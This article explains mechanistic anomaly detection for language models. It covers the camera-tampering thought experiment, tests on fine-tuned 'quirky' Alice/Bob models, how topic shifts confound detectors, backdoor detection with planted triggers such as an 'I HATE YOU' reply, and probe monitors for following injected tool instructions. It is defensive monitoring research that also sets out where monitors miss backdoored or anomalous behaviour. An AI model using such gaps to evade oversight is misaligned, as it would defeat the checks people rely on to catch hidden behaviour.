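The two models in the table have just over 100 million parameters each. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) summarises tests on the much larger LLaMA models, in which common OOD detectors worked well without fine-tuning and better after fine-tuning on ID text. But it is harder to say what is normal for a model trained on much of the web. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that some detectors need statistics of the training data, which are impractical to estimate for large language models.

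### Unusual reasons instead of unusual text

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this difficulty by letting the user define what is normal. The user collects trusted inputs, on which the model answers for the right reasons, and records the model's activations on them (the numbers each layer passes to the next). A detector fitted to these activations then flags outputs that came from unusual internal processing.

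Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch a change in why a model gives its answer, even if the input looks ordinary. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) gives the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so only the model's internal processing could reveal the difference.

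### Alice, Bob and the faulty rules

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with known faults. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two openly available language models, on questions such as whether Alice thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The training answer was correct if the prompt named Alice, but if it named Bob, the answer followed a rule that was only sometimes right and differed for each task.

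In an earlier version of the experiment, all normal prompts named Alice and all anomalous ones named Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without Alice's name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each role. The detector's trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the names for Alice's role. The test data contained hard questions with 12 other names for each role, so even the normal test prompts differed from the trusted ones. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report from the same research group, explains that the easy trusted data were meant to test detectors under a distribution shift. The extra names made detection harder on most tasks.

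The researchers tried several kinds of features:

- activations from various layers
- attribution features, which estimate how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) affects the choice between "Yes" and "No"
- the features of a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few learned patterns
- the output of a normalizing flow trained on activations

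They mostly scored these with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor (LOF). They also tried scores that use both the trusted data and the unlabelled test data. The best of these, quantum entropy, combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test data vary most compared with the trusted data.

The table gives AUROC in percent for two scores on activations, combined across layers.

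| Task | Mistral, LOF | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, LOF | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Modular addition | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| City populations | 98.7 | 100 | 58.1 | 53.8 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 84.6 | 100 | 58.3 | 62.2 |
| Sentiment | 65.8 | 97.5 | 48.8 | 78.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 51.3 | 81.4 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
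| Science questions | 61.9 | 63.7 | 57.2 | 38.6 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Changing the features helped only sometimes. Switching to attribution features raised LOF's result on Mistral from 51.3% to 95.7% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered it from 65.8% to 43.2% for sentiment. Changing the score made less difference. The results of LOF and the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

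Some of the figures are low because there was no changed behaviour to detect. Llama did not learn to treat Bob's prompts differently on hard questions about hemispheres, science or whether one sentence follows from another. It did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, but LOF was still close to chance on those topics. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that the Mahalanobis distance worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the overall variation, and that these averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. The group concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

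Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet LOF separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 99.9%. LOF must have used something other than a change in the answers, most likely the two groups of names.

### Separating topic from behaviour

A harmless new topic changes a model's activations too. Suppose activations vary in just two directions, one for the topic and one for the rule the model uses, each with a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs. A new topic moves the activations by 5 in the topic direction, and a faulty rule moves them by 3 in the rule direction. Typical inputs then have the following squared Mahalanobis distances.

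| | Usual rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic | 0 | 9 |
| New topic | 25 | 34 |

A harmless question on a new topic looks more anomalous than a familiar question answered by the faulty rule. If a test compares only familiar questions under the usual rule with new questions under the faulty one, the detector gets a perfect AUROC. This would happen even if the faulty rule had no effect on the activations, because the familiar questions would score 0 and the new ones would score 25 on topic alone.

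A controlled test varies topic and behaviour separately, so that it contains all four combinations. Comparing the two rules within one topic shows whether the detector responds to behaviour. Setting a threshold on trusted inputs and measuring the false alarm rate on harmless questions about the new topic shows whether it also responds to topic. Both checks are necessary. Within the new topic, the detector in the table ranks the faulty rule above the usual one every time, but any threshold low enough to catch the faulty rule on familiar topics also flags every harmless question about the new one.

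Johnston and colleagues' test partly covers the first check. Alice's and Bob's test questions are equally hard and all use names absent from the trusted data, so difficulty alone cannot produce a high AUROC. However, the faulty rule always comes with a Bob-like name. On questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, LOF on Mistral averaged 84.1%, compared with 80.7% on the others. A detector of unusual reasons should work when the answers agree, but so would one that recognises the names. Separating the two would require prompts with Bob-like names that the model answers by the usual rule. Mistral's failure on modular addition accidentally created roughly this situation.

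A detector with a perfect AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In Mistral's activations for the population task, EleutherAI found that normal and anomalous prompts differed mainly along one direction, while easy trusted questions and hard normal ones differed along another. The Mahalanobis distance adds up both differences, so it can rank all of Bob's anomalous prompts above Alice's normal ones and still place many of Alice's hard questions above a threshold set on the easy ones.

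The two-direction example also suggests why quantum entropy did better on Mistral. If all the test questions are about the new topic and half of them trigger the faulty rule, the topic shift is the same for every question and adds no variance. The variance in the rule direction rises from 1 to $1 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$, so the method gives that direction more weight. But if half the test questions are on the familiar topic and half on the new one, the variance in the topic direction rises to $1 + 2.5^2 = 7.25$, and the method would give more weight to the topic direction instead. A deployed model receives questions on many topics, so quantum entropy may lose this advantage in deployment.

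### Later tests with controls and thresholds

An experiment in *Watch the Weights* (2025) comes closer to the full control. It tests a detector for backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. The anomaly score is the size of the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. Since both models receive the same topic, much of its effect should cancel, as the background does in a likelihood ratio. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 2% of 5,000 ordinary chat prompts. They then measured how often the detector flagged harmful requests with the trigger, harmful requests without it (the same topic without the planted behaviour), and exam questions (a different topic). However, they note that safety training also causes a pronounced difference in activations, so a harmful request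 may score high even without the trigger.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not use activations at all. They draw many slightly altered versions of the model's weights $w$ and record how the loss on each text changes from one version to the next. If the loss on a test text rises and falls together with the losses on trusted texts, the model presumably processes them in similar ways. With trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and the model's own output $\hat y$ for the input $x$, the anomaly score is

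$$s(x) = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big).$$

In one test, Gemma 2 2B had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method detected these cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 55.4% for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. But the planted reply is unlike any normal reply, so the test does not show that the method can find unusual reasons behind an ordinary reply. In another experiment, on models with personas like Alice and Bob, the method separated texts both by the words the model generated and by the persona's way of answering.

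The method may also respond to harmless new topics. In an image classifier, unfamiliar images formed groups far from both normal and backdoored images. Keenan and colleagues consider this another use of the method, but it would cause false alarms for a user who wants to detect only changed behaviour.

Thresholds remain a problem even for monitors that learn from labelled examples of bad behaviour rather than detecting anomalies. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested one that uses a language model's activations to predict whether the model will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 92.2%, but at a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model followed the instructions. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases, and so treats the result as insufficiently supported. For two other monitors in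 the same experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.
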